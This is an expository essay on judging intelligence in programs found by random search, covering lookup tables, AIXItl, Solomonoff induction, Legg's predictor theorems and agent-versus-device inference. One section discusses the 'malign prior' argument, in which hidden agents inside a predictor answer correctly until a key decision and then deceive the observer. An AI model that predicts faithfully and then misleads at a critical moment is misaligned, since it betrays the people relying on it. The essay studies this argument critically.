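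McDermott insists on the full table. If programmers shorten it with tricks, such as a variable for the judge's name, they are doing ordinary AI research, and the resulting program may no longer be as simple as Block's. He also excludes a table whose replies come from actors who have played through every conversation in advance, because he says the judge is then really talking to the actors, with a delay.

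His own reply starts with a program that accurately models the mind of a person he calls Aunt Bertha. He leaves open whether the program has conscious experiences. If such a model is impossible, the debate about intelligent programs has little point. In an hour, the model can go through finitely many states, and it almost certainly never returns to an earlier one because its state includes a record of what has happened. Its possible states therefore form a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might type, and this tree has the same form as Block's table.

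Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with its stored result. If a computer automatically does this to every calculation in the model of Aunt Bertha, it turns the model into the table. McDermott argues that we should therefore attribute the same mental states to the table as to the model. At the least, we can't assume that the table isn't intelligent.

This reply shows that a program can be a table without having a trivial origin. But a critic could use McDermott's own rule about actors to object. Filling in the table seems to require working out what the model would say in every conversation, which is much like running the model. The table might then only play back earlier thinking, like the recording of the actors.

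In a search among random programs, this disagreement matters less. A table written out in full has at least one bit per entry, so coin flips produce it with a probability of at most about $2^{-10^{18{,}350}}$. Smith cites estimates of between $10^{12}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses in a human brain. Even if a model of the brain needed 1,000 bits for each of $10^{15}$ synapses, it would be only $10^{18}$ bits long, so coin flips would be far more likely to produce it than the table.

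A much shorter program could contain the model, use it to fill in the table, and then look up the replies. It would be only slightly longer than the model. So if a random program uses Block's table, it almost certainly contains a short recipe for the replies. The recipe may be a model like Aunt Bertha, and we can look for intelligence there, whether or not we consider the table intelligent.

### Tables against specialists

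Suppose we make the same comparison for a shorter exam, with 10,100 yes-or-no questions whose answers have no pattern. A table needs about 10,100 bits to store the answers, ignoring the few extra bits for the lookup code. Suppose also that a general program of 10,000 bits passes. Coin flips produce the table with probability $2^{-10{,}100}$ and the general program with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the general program is $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as likely. Every additional question doubles this advantage, so it seems we can exclude tables by making the exam longer.

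But suppose a 6,000-bit specialist that can only answer this kind of question also passes. If we pick a random program that passes, it is $2^{4{,}000}$ times as likely to be the specialist as the general program.

This example is impossible as it stands. If the answers have no pattern, even for someone who has read the questions, then any program that gets them all right must store them in some form and can't be much shorter than 10,100 bits. Neither the general program nor the specialist would therefore pass. The comparison only makes sense if the answers follow a rule that the general program can find.

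Suppose each question shows a row of 200 zeros and ones and asks whether the next digit is a one. The tester makes each row by flipping a coin to get a new block of between 20 and 50 digits, then repeating the block until the row is full. The answers alone look like 10,100 coin flips, so a table that ignores the contents of the rows still needs about 10,100 bits. But a program that reads a row can find the block and continue it. Both the general program, which searches for patterns of all kinds, and the specialist, which searches only for repetition, can do this.

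With this change, all three programs pass, and the figures for their relative likelihood are correct. A longer test guards against programs that memorise the answers, but not against programs that can handle only one narrow kind of problem. A real specialist in repeating blocks might need only a few lines of code, which would make it even more likely.

A program that memorises answers can also be much shorter if it is allowed some wrong answers. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, a program could store the first 4,040 answers and output "yes" for the other 6,060 questions. It would get about half of those right, which brings its score to about 70 per cent. The program would be roughly 4,040 bits long, shorter than both the general program and the specialist.

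A more efficient program needs only about 1,200 bits. It generates a long series of random-looking lists of answers and stores only the position of the first one that is at least 70 per cent correct. About one in $2^{1{,}200}$ of all possible lists is that accurate, so the position takes about 1,200 bits to store. The exam would need more than about 84,000 questions to make this kind of memorising program longer than the 10,000-bit general program.

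A second exam is an easier way to catch memorisers. If the tester chooses a program first and then asks 100 new questions, a program that only memorised the old answers gets all the new ones right with probability $2^{-100}$. If the tester repeats this with enough candidates, some will pass by luck. The specialist still passes unless the new questions are of a different kind.

To exclude specialists, the exam needs enough different kinds of question that a collection of specialists is longer than a general program. If a second kind requires another specialist of 6,000 bits, the two total 12,000 bits, and the general program is $2^{2{,}000}$ times as likely as the pair. But specialists can often share code. If 5,000 of the 6,000 bits are the same for every kind of question, each new kind adds only 1,000 bits, and the exam needs at least six kinds before the collection, at 11,000 bits, is longer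 than the general program.

The tester also mustn't draw the questions from too simple a source. Suppose a program of $g$ bits turns coin flips into questions and answers. A specialist containing this program could use the genie's computer to run it on every possible series of coin flips, up to the number of flips the tester uses. It could then find every series that produces the question it was asked, and give the answer that most of them lead to. This specialist is only slightly longer than $g$ bits, however many kinds of question there are. The earlier inequality $k \le t + c$ similarly implies that if an exam that always finishes is much shorter than every intelligent program, some unintelligent program can pass it.

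One solution is to use a generator that can produce any computable pattern, for example by running random programs, as AIQ does to create its environments. A program that specialises in this exam must be able to find any such pattern, so it is a general predictor. It still might not be intelligent if intelligence also requires other abilities, such as planning, but the exam can cover those if its random programs respond to the candidate's actions.

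### Selection by proof

A proof can cover situations that an exam leaves out. AIXItl, a computable substitute for AIXI, uses proofs to select programs. The letters $t$ and $l$ stand for the limits on the programs' running time and length.

At every step, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on. The estimate alone can't identify a good program, because a bad one can output an arbitrarily high number. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* therefore accepts only programs with a proof that, after any history, the estimate is no higher than the program's expected future reward, averaged over possible environments with more weight on simpler ones.

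AIXItl works as follows:

1. It lists all possible proofs up to a chosen length and checks each one. This is a mechanical task, and it always finishes because there are only finitely many.
2. It keeps every program of at most $l$ bits that has a proof that it never overrates itself.
3. At each step, it runs all these programs on the history so far, for at most $t$ time steps each. If a program doesn't finish in time, its claim counts as zero.
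4. It takes the action chosen by the program with the highest claim. It then observes the result and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The table shows how this works with four programs, all short and fast enough.

| Program | Reward it can expect | Reward it claims | Proof within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | no, because the claim is false |

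AIXItl follows A. It safely ignores D, but it also misses B and C, which are both better than A.

The best program can change from one step to the next. A chess specialist may make the highest claim while the history looks like a game of chess, and another program may take over when the game ends. AIXItl can use each specialist where it does well, so it doesn't need to exclude them. It also allows tables that are short enough and whose claims have proofs, because it recognises provable success however a program achieves it.

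*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* compares AIXItl with each program that meets the limits on length, time and proof. If we rank programs by their claims, AIXItl is at least as good as each of these programs, because it always follows the highest claim. This doesn't make it at least as good as every program of that length and speed.

The most obvious omission is a program like B, which does well although no short proof shows it. For example, a program may have learned its methods by trial and error, so that even someone with its complete code can't prove how well it will do in every situation. Allowing longer proofs would admit some of these programs, but not those for which the axioms provide no proof of any length. In principle, extra code could add a low claim to such a program's actions, which may be easier to prove. But AIXItl would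 then treat the program like C and follow it only when no other program claimed more.

AIXItl can also miss programs because of its limits on length and time, although the genie's computer allows these limits to be as high as you like. If the length limit $l$ is 1,000 bits, there are up to about $2^{1{,}001}$ programs to run at every step. An infinitely fast computer could run them all immediately, but it still couldn't find a proof where none exists.

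## What Solomonoff induction contributes

Unlike AIXItl, which selects programs by proof, Solomonoff induction checks what programs print against data. It predicts a sequence in five steps:

1. Run every program on the reference machine.
2. Discard each program whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Give each remaining program $p$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$.
4. Give each possible next symbol a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight.
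5. Look at the actual next symbol and return to step 2.

To see how this works, pretend that only four programs exist.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 16/64 | 000000… |
| B | 3 bits | 8/64 | 010101… |
| C | 5 bits | 2/64 | 011011… |
| D | 6 bits | 1/64 | 011111… |

Suppose C produces the true sequence. All four programs start with 0, so the first symbol eliminates none of them. A then has 16/27 of the weight and predicts another 0, which leaves 41 per cent for the correct symbol, 1. That 1 eliminates A. B now has most of the weight and is also wrong, so the next 1 gets only 27 per cent. After that, C outweighs D by two to one, and the correct 0 gets 67 per cent. Only C then remains, and every later prediction is right.

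The weighted combination of all the programs, called a *mixture*, can also predict data from sources that involve chance. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, report Solomonoff's proof that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For example, no short program prints the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but a program can consist of a short decoder followed by bits that record the tosses. The most compact decoders use fewer bits for heads than for tails, so about 70 per cent of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print heads next.

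### A limit on the total error

Suppose a program of $k$ bits prints the true sequence. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives to the correct symbol at step $t$. This is the share of the weight that survives the step, so if we multiply $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_t$ together, we get the share that survives all $t$ steps. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and it never falls below $2^{-k}$ because the true program always survives. The product is therefore never less than $2^{-k}$. If we take logarithms and use the fact that $1-p \le -\ln p$, we get

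$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}-\ln p_t \;\le\; k\ln 2.$$

The total probability that the mixture ever gives to wrong next symbols is at most the left side. For $k = 1{,}000$ the limit is about 693, even if the sequence is infinite. In the example with four programs, the total was about 1.65, below the limit of 3.47 for the five-bit program C. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a similar one-line derivation of the limit.

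We can also count mistakes, meaning the times when the correct symbol gets a probability of one half or less. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The weight can halve at most 1,000 times before only the true program's $2^{-1{,}000}$ is left, so there are at most 1,000 mistakes. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, a limit of this size is in a sense tight, so we can't hope for a much better one that covers every sequence. The limit doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. They might all come in the first few thousand symbols, or one might come after a billion years of correct predictions.

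A related result doesn't assume that any program generates the data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats the mixture as a pool of predictors, each of which gives a probability to the next symbol. A predictor that gave probability $q$ to the symbol that appears loses $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Whatever the sequence, the mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more in total than a predictor that starts with a share $w$ of the weight. This is because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is at least $w$ times the predictor's. For example, if a weather forecaster has a share of $2^{-1{,}000}$, the mixture loses on average at most 0.0001 bits a day more than the forecaster over ten million days.

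### Generators and predictors

The mixture predicts well, but the programs in it that match the data longest don't have to be intelligent, because they only generate the data. A short program that calculates planetary orbits can print the positions of the planets for centuries ahead without noticing or learning anything. If the data switched to stock prices, it would go on printing planetary positions.

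The programs in this procedure never receive the data. The observer compares their output with the data, and all the learning happens in steps 2 to 4, where some programs drop out and the others gain a larger share. The good predictor is the mixture as a whole, which isn't computable and so isn't one of the programs in the search.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows how easily a program that generates a sequence can pass for one that predicts it. A little added code counts the symbols seen so far, runs the generator until it has printed one more than that, and outputs the last symbol. The resulting program predicts its own sequence perfectly, but it ignores everything about the data except their length.

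The shortest predictor that can learn a sequence may also be far shorter than the shortest program that generates it. Legg defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Suppose a block of a million random bits repeats for ever. Any program that generates this sequence needs about a million bits to store the block. But a short predictor can learn the sequence by looking for repetition, because it can read the block from the data. The same predictor can learn every other repeating sequence, however long the block. Legg therefore defines a second kind of complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that can learn a sequence. It is never much greater than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and in this example it is far smaller.

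Solomonoff induction may not favour programs that contain a mind, even when the data come from one. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, or about 400,000 bits of plain text, and a program that simply contains the text is about that long. A simulation of the speaker's brain might have to specify $10^{12}$ synapses or more. Unless brains have much shorter descriptions, the programs with the most weight would therefore contain a compressed transcript and no speaker. A model of the speaker might get more weight if the transcript were long enough, but whoever collected the transcript must already have recognised the speaker as intelligent.

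### The mixture as a yardstick

The mixture can still help us judge a candidate. We can give both the same sequences, one symbol at a time, and compare their total losses. If the candidate loses 2,300 bits on a sequence of 10,000 symbols and the mixture loses 1,000, the candidate is 1,300 bits behind. The orbit program, turned into a predictor by Legg's method, would do very well on its own sequence and very badly on nearly all others, so we need many sequences from different sources to detect such a specialised program.

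Solomonoff suggested using his theory as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg doubts that it is much of a standard, because for any computable prediction method we can choose a universal machine and limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Even a very poor method approximates some version of the ideal, so we have to choose a reference machine before we can ask how close a candidate comes.

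The choice of machine matters less on long sequences. If each of two machines can run the other's programs with a 100,000-bit interpreter, their mixtures' total losses differ by at most 100,000 bits on any sequence. Over a billion symbols, that is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. Over 10,000 symbols, the limit is 10 bits per symbol, which is too loose to be useful. Sterkenburg adds that two mixtures can have nearly the same average loss without ever agreeing on every prediction.

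A fast computer could only approximate the mixture, and we would again have to choose the approximation. The yardstick also measures only how well a candidate predicts, so a good result is evidence of a mind only if intelligence consists of prediction.

### Is compression intelligence?

Some researchers hold that it is, and they often put this in terms of compression, the ability to store data in fewer bits. We can turn a predictor into a compressor by encoding each symbol in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gave it. A predictor that always gives 7/8 to the correct symbol needs about 0.19 bits per symbol, so it would compress a million binary symbols to about 193,000 bits. We can also turn a compressor into a predictor by compressing the data once with a 0 added to the end and once with a 1, then predicting the symbol that gives the shorter file.

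There is a good case for this view, since almost any kind of knowledge can help to predict a text. If a text contains the words "17 times 24 is", a predictor that can multiply saves about ten bits on the next three digits compared with one that guesses. Someone who understands the characters in a novel can better predict what they will say. Legg also notes that an agent has to predict which actions will lead to rewards, so acting well requires prediction. For a programmer with the genie's computer, prediction also has a big practical advantage, because the next symbol in the data shows whether a prediction was right and nobody has to judge it.

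However, we may learn very little about a program from the short file it produced. The orbit program is an excellent compression of centuries of astronomical tables. People needed great intelligence to find the laws behind it, but the genie's computer could find such a program by trying the shortest programs first. You could reply that a search which finds the laws of planetary motion is intelligent, however crude its method. This is much the same disagreement as the one over Block's lookup table.

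Compression also counts every bit equally, which is another difficulty. In a film, the flicker of leaves takes up far more bits than the plot, so a program that models leaves slightly better might compress the film more than one that understands why the characters are quarrelling. This seems to me the more serious objection to using the score in a search, since the search would select whatever saves the most bits.

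A predictor also doesn't choose actions. On an infinitely fast computer, a few lines of code can add this ability by running the predictor on every possible plan and choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward. But the predictions then have to be accurate for plans that nobody has tried, and the predictor may have learned only from passive observation.

Sterkenburg questions whether compression explains why Solomonoff induction works. The proof of its success requires every program in the pool to have some positive weight, but doesn't require short programs to have more. He also proves that, under certain technical conditions, we can replace the fair coin flips with other computable sources of random bits and still get the same class of mixtures. With unfair coin flips, a program's weight no longer depends only on its length. And since every predictor can be turned into a compressor,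 every predictor favours data that are simple by its own standard. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

Sterkenburg applies this to a finding about random neural networks, which we can think of as another kind of random program. Mingard and colleagues gave a network random parameters and checked which function it computed. Functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly came up much more often than others. They suggest a link with Solomonoff induction, which might help to explain why trained networks perform so well on new data. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the link explains little, because the network is biased towards one particular kind of simplicity and we still need to know which data that suits.

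### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg's main theorem limits what a short program can learn to predict, even though Solomonoff induction has a very short definition. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to $n$ bits, then the predictor's own complexity is at least $n$ bits, apart from a constant. A predictor here is a program that always produces a prediction after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many.

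To prove this, he takes any given predictor and constructs a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing all the previous symbols. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010….

A program for this sequence only needs a copy of the predictor and a few lines to reverse its output. So if the predictor has complexity $K(p)$, the sequence has complexity at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a constant. The predictor never learns this sequence. If it learns every sequence of up to $n$ bits, the sequence must therefore be more complex than that, which gives

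$$K(p) + c > n.$$

Random guessing doesn't help, because we can write down whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely. It then does no better than chance.

Legg also shows that predictors only slightly longer than $n$ bits are enough. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print for ever. To predict the symbol after the first $t$, a predictor with $h$ stored in its code runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $t+1$ symbols. It then picks one whose first $t$ symbols match the data and uses its next symbol. Once $t$ is large enough, only programs that print for ever reach $t+1$ symbols, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. For $n = 1{,}000$, storing $h$ takes about 1,020 bits and replaces the halting oracle that an exact calculation would need.

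However, we don't know $h$, and in general we can't prove that a particular value is correct. This follows from Legg's other theorem. For any fixed system of axioms, once the level of complexity is high enough, we can't use the axioms to prove of any specific predictor that it learns all sequences up to that level. Such predictors exist at every level, so infinitely many true statements of this kind can't be proved from those axioms.

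The proof assumes that everything the axioms prove about predictors is true. A program could go through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of up to $n$ bits, and then print that predictor. The program consists of the axioms, some code for checking proofs, and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If the program is 2,000 bits long for $n = 10{,}000$ and its search succeeds, those 2,000 bits are a description of the predictor it prints. But by the main theorem, that predictor has a complexity close to 10,000 bits, so the search must fail and no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and reference machines, the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$.

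He concludes that we can't discover the most powerful predictors through mathematics and would have to develop them mainly by experiment. He extends both theorems to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict too. A search like AIXItl's would therefore never find a proof that an agent has this kind of general ability, however long the proofs it considered.

This is a smaller problem for the search than it sounds, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are all extraordinarily slow to compute, as Legg also proves. He describes a short predictor that, after seeing $n$ symbols, runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one that matches the data. It learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$th symbol within $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. At 300 symbols, this limit is about $10^{90}$ steps, far more than any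 physical computer could perform. One short program can therefore provably learn every sequence that a physical computer could produce.

Salamon and colleagues mention a short learner that predicts at least as well as any computable predictor. It must therefore run on a machine that can complete infinitely many steps. On a fast computer that can complete only finitely many, Legg's time-limited version is a good substitute. Its length is unknown, but it suggests that a very general predictor need not be long.

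### Reasoners inside short programs

The surviving programs discussed so far are mechanisms like the orbit program. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some surviving programs may contain intelligent beings who predict the observer's data in order to influence the observer. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in more detail and adds examples. "Malign" refers to the possibility that these beings would use their influence for their own ends.

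Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the observer's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. With these names, the argument has the following premises:

- People in Predictoria use the universal prior to predict some data, such as the readings of a camera, and base important decisions on the predictions.
- The straightforward program for these data simulates Predictoria's physics and also specifies where in that universe the camera is. The location may take many bits.
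- Another program simulates Adversaria, a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves and spreads. The program needs no extra bits to describe this life, because it arises from the laws.
- The inhabitants of Adversaria work out that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior, and they want to affect that person's decisions.
- They find a way to control what the program containing them prints. They make it print Predictoria's data correctly until an important decision, and then print something that serves their purposes.

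For this to work, the program for Adversaria must be about as short as the straightforward one, or shorter. It might save bits because its inhabitants can choose which data to imitate. Suppose only one camera in a billion affects an important decision. The straightforward program must specify one camera among all of them, while the inhabitants of Adversaria only have to choose among the important ones. This saves about 30 bits, which would give their program about a billion times the weight if everything else were equal.

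The two programs print the same symbols until the crucial moment, so an observer can't use the data before then to distinguish them. Nor could the observer tell, just by comparing outputs, that one program contains a civilisation. If Christiano is right, a search for good predictions could find programs that contain minds without anyone noticing.

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether the limit on total error protects the observer. One argued that induction with limits on length and running time has a similar bound, so its predictions would be reliable. Another replied that a program with its own goals can predict correctly for as long as it needs to and make its errors only when they matter. The reply seems right to me. If the straightforward program has 1,000 bits, the bound allows up to 1,000 serious mistakes, and one well-timed mistake may be enough. False predictions about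 options that the observer then rejects would never be discovered.

A more fundamental objection is that the inhabitants of Adversaria can't know what their program prints. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* considers a machine with a separate output tape that it can write on but never read. Nothing on this tape affects the simulated world, so the inhabitants can't learn about the tape by observation. In one example, the machine has 80 output instructions, and each could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they would face $3^{80}$ equally likely possibilities. A correct guess would take about 127 bits, which could easily cancel any bits they saved elsewhere. And if their world's output has matched the data so far, the safest way to keep it matching might be to change nothing.

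Christiano replied that the straightforward program has the same problem. Very few output rules happen to read one particular camera's signal, and whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make it easy to read. The inhabitants of Adversaria could use many signals at once, such as unusually high-energy experiments, star-sized patterns of matter or vast numbers of cameras. They don't need to know which one works, as long as output rules that read one of their signals are more common than rules that read the camera. He conceded that the camera has some advantages, since it comes earlier in history and its world has less going on in it, but expected them to be small.

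He also thinks the attempt could take few resources. Even if a civilisation had only a 1 per cent chance of making the attempt, the program would lose just seven bits' worth of weight. His critic objects that reasonable beings don't commit resources to wild guesses about an output they can't observe, and that describing beings who do would take extra bits at every step.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the manipulators also have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply is that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That is true, but it doesn't show that an efficient enough algorithm exists for this problem. Adversaria is a computable universe, so its inhabitants can't calculate the prior exactly.

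Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument. If so, replacing the universal prior might not remove the problem, since any reasoner who takes seriously the possibility of living in a simulation might face it.

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument because he thought that if Solomonoff induction gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that its data reach a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, the data could come from the inside of a star. The straightforward program therefore needs bits to specify an intelligent observer, while the program for Adversaria needs almost none for this, because Adversaria's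 inhabitants only care about observers who make decisions.

He still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes many bits. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other universes. If there are several such worlds, their inhabitants may also have to coordinate. Predictoria should be simple too, or the manipulators would have to run many more simulations to include it.

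Running many simulations may help the manipulators less than it seems to. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about as much weight as the real one. In the comments, Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. This makes sense because a program has to specify which simulation its output comes from, which takes about 40 bits when there are a trillion.

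The threat should also shrink with time. A program has to specify when the manipulators intervene, and only a few moments have short descriptions. Each of these moments that passes without an intervention rules out the programs that predicted one then. But this happens slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the possibility of intervention might influence Predictoria's decisions for many years.

Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject since 2018, the most recent by Wyeth. The dispute depends on the lengths of two programs that nobody has written. One commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail at one of the obstacles he describes, or at another, once someone tries to make it precise.

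## Telling an agent from a mechanism by its behaviour

Universal intelligence and Dobrev's exam measure how well a program pursues a goal that the observer has chosen. A random program may be pursuing a different goal, or none at all. The observer can instead watch the program and ask whether some goal explains its behaviour.

Daniel Dennett described two strategies for predicting a system. In the *physical stance*, you use what you know about its parts and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well each stance suits different systems. Newton's laws suit a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.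 AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple: "if it's colder than the setting, start heating", or "keep the temperature close to the setting".

### Agents and devices on a grid

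Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a program that maps the history so far directly to a probability for each possible next action. An *agent* has a utility function $u$, which gives each history a value, and it usually takes the action with the highest expected value. In the most general version of the theory, a device $d$ of $\ell(d)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(d)}$, and a utility function of $\ell(u)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$. If $a$ stands for the observed actions and $o$ for the observations the program received, the two mixtures are

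$$M_{\text{dev}}(a\mid o)=\sum_d 2^{-\ell(d)}\,d(a\mid o),\qquad M_{\text{agt}}(a\mid o)=\sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\pi_u(a\mid o),$$

where $\pi_u(a\mid o)$ is the probability that an agent with the goal $u$ would have taken these actions. If the observer starts with no preference between agent and device, the odds that the program is an agent are $M_{\text{agt}}/M_{\text{dev}}$. The description of an agent only has to include its goal, because the method for planning comes free.

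Suppose a program climbs a staircase-shaped corridor, repeatedly moving two cells right and then one up. After nine moves it reaches a red balloon. Three other balloons lie behind its starting point, and all four have equal weight as possible goals.

We don't know how reliably an agent would choose the best move, so we start with every error rate equally likely. The chance that its first move is the best one is then 1/2, and after $n$ best moves in a row the chance of another is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Nine best moves therefore have a probability of $1/2 \times 2/3 \times \dots \times 9/10 = 1/10$. The red balloon has a weight of 1/4 and the other three goals add almost nothing, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/40.

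A device here reacts only to its own last move and the cell in front of it. If the program starts out facing up, it meets three situations, three times each:

- After a move up, there is a wall ahead, and it goes right.
- After a move to the right, the next cell is empty, and it goes right again.
- After a move to the right, there is a wall ahead, and it goes up.

The device mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in a new situation. After $n$ identical responses, the probability of the same response again is $(n+1)/(n+4)$, so the probability of three identical responses in a row is $1/4 \times 2/5 \times 3/6 = 1/20$. The probability of this happening in all three situations is $1/8{,}000$. The odds are 200 to 1 that the program is an agent.

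But suppose it walks past the balloon and climbs for another nine moves. The device's rules still predict every move, while none of the four goals explains the whole path. The odds are now more than 10,000 to 1 that it is a device.

Orseau and colleagues used these formulas in their experiments, with a triangle that they steered around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the table, a cost of $n$ bits means that a mixture gave the whole path a probability of $2^{-n}$, so the lower cost wins. (The original figures use natural logarithms.)

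| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | agent |
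| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | device, 92% |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The path that changes direction counts as agency only under a version of the agent mixture that lets an agent switch goals occasionally. Without switching, the path's description length as an agent rises to 132.9 bits, and it is classified as a device.

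The last row is less informative than it looks, because its 92% probability of a device assumes that every program is either one of these devices or one of these agents. Giving the four moves equal probabilities encodes a hundred random choices in exactly 200 bits, fewer than either mixture needs. The wall-following result also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues note that people may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but their agents can only have balloons as goals.

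### The cost of a planner

In the experiments, the devices can't plan. In the general theory they can, because the device mixture contains every computable device. One of these is an interpreter that takes a utility function, works out the best action, and performs it. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, any agent can be redescribed as a device for $c$ extra bits. This gives

$$M_{\text{dev}} \ge 2^{-c} M_{\text{agt}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{M_{\text{agt}}}{M_{\text{dev}}} \le 2^{c}.$$

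The odds in favour of an agent can't exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches the program. Early on, each well-chosen move is evidence of a goal. Once the observer has seen enough moves to justify the extra bits needed to describe a planner, both mixtures predict the next move about equally well, and further moves hardly change the odds.

The limit on the odds in favour of an agent may be very high. If the interpreter takes ten lines of code of 40 characters each, or 3,200 bits, the limit is $2^{3{,}200}$ to 1, which is more than anyone needs. But a reference machine could have a built-in two-bit instruction for planning, and then the odds would never exceed 4 to 1. The limit therefore depends on which reference machine someone chooses, as universal intelligence does.

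Evidence against agency is also limited if we allow an agent's goal to be defined by a device's actions. For any deterministic device, we can define a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the device would take. An agent with this goal behaves like the device, and its description is only slightly longer than the device's.

Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices by running time as well as length, so that planning lowers a device's weight. But agents then have an unfair advantage, because their planning time isn't counted, and almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose lowering the weight of a utility function from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. This change seems rather arbitrary, and it is hard to see why an observer with an infinitely fast computer should penalise running time at all.

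### Many readings of the same program

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs are consistent with a program's behaviour. They assume that the observer knows how the program would respond to any series of inputs. An observer with unlimited computing power could find this out for any finite series by running the program, as long as the program always responds.

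A program's beliefs and goals can be described together by an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a hidden success signal. The program counts as rational for that environment if no other program has a higher probability of getting at least one success there. The environment represents the beliefs an observer attributes to the program, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

Every program has at least one such reading. In an environment where success is impossible, for example, all programs do equally well, so all are rational. Requiring that the program be the only best one excludes this trivial case, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic program meets even this stricter requirement in some environment. In the environment constructed for the proof, any action other than the one the program takes makes success permanently impossible.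 Leike and Hutter used a similar environment to make AIXI follow a fixed policy. A program that chooses at random can't be the only best one, because if a mixture of behaviours is optimal, so is each behaviour in it.

A program usually has many interpretations, and they need not be similar. McGregor and colleagues say their result is, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it challenges attempts like *Agents and Devices* to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour.

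I don't think this defeats Orseau and colleagues' comparison. A program that follows a complicated table can always be read consistently as believing that any departure from the table would be a disaster. But specifying that belief requires the whole table, so describing the program this way is no shorter than giving the table. McGregor and colleagues say that such readings will rarely if ever be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank readings. They suspect the solution involves limits on what an agent can compute.

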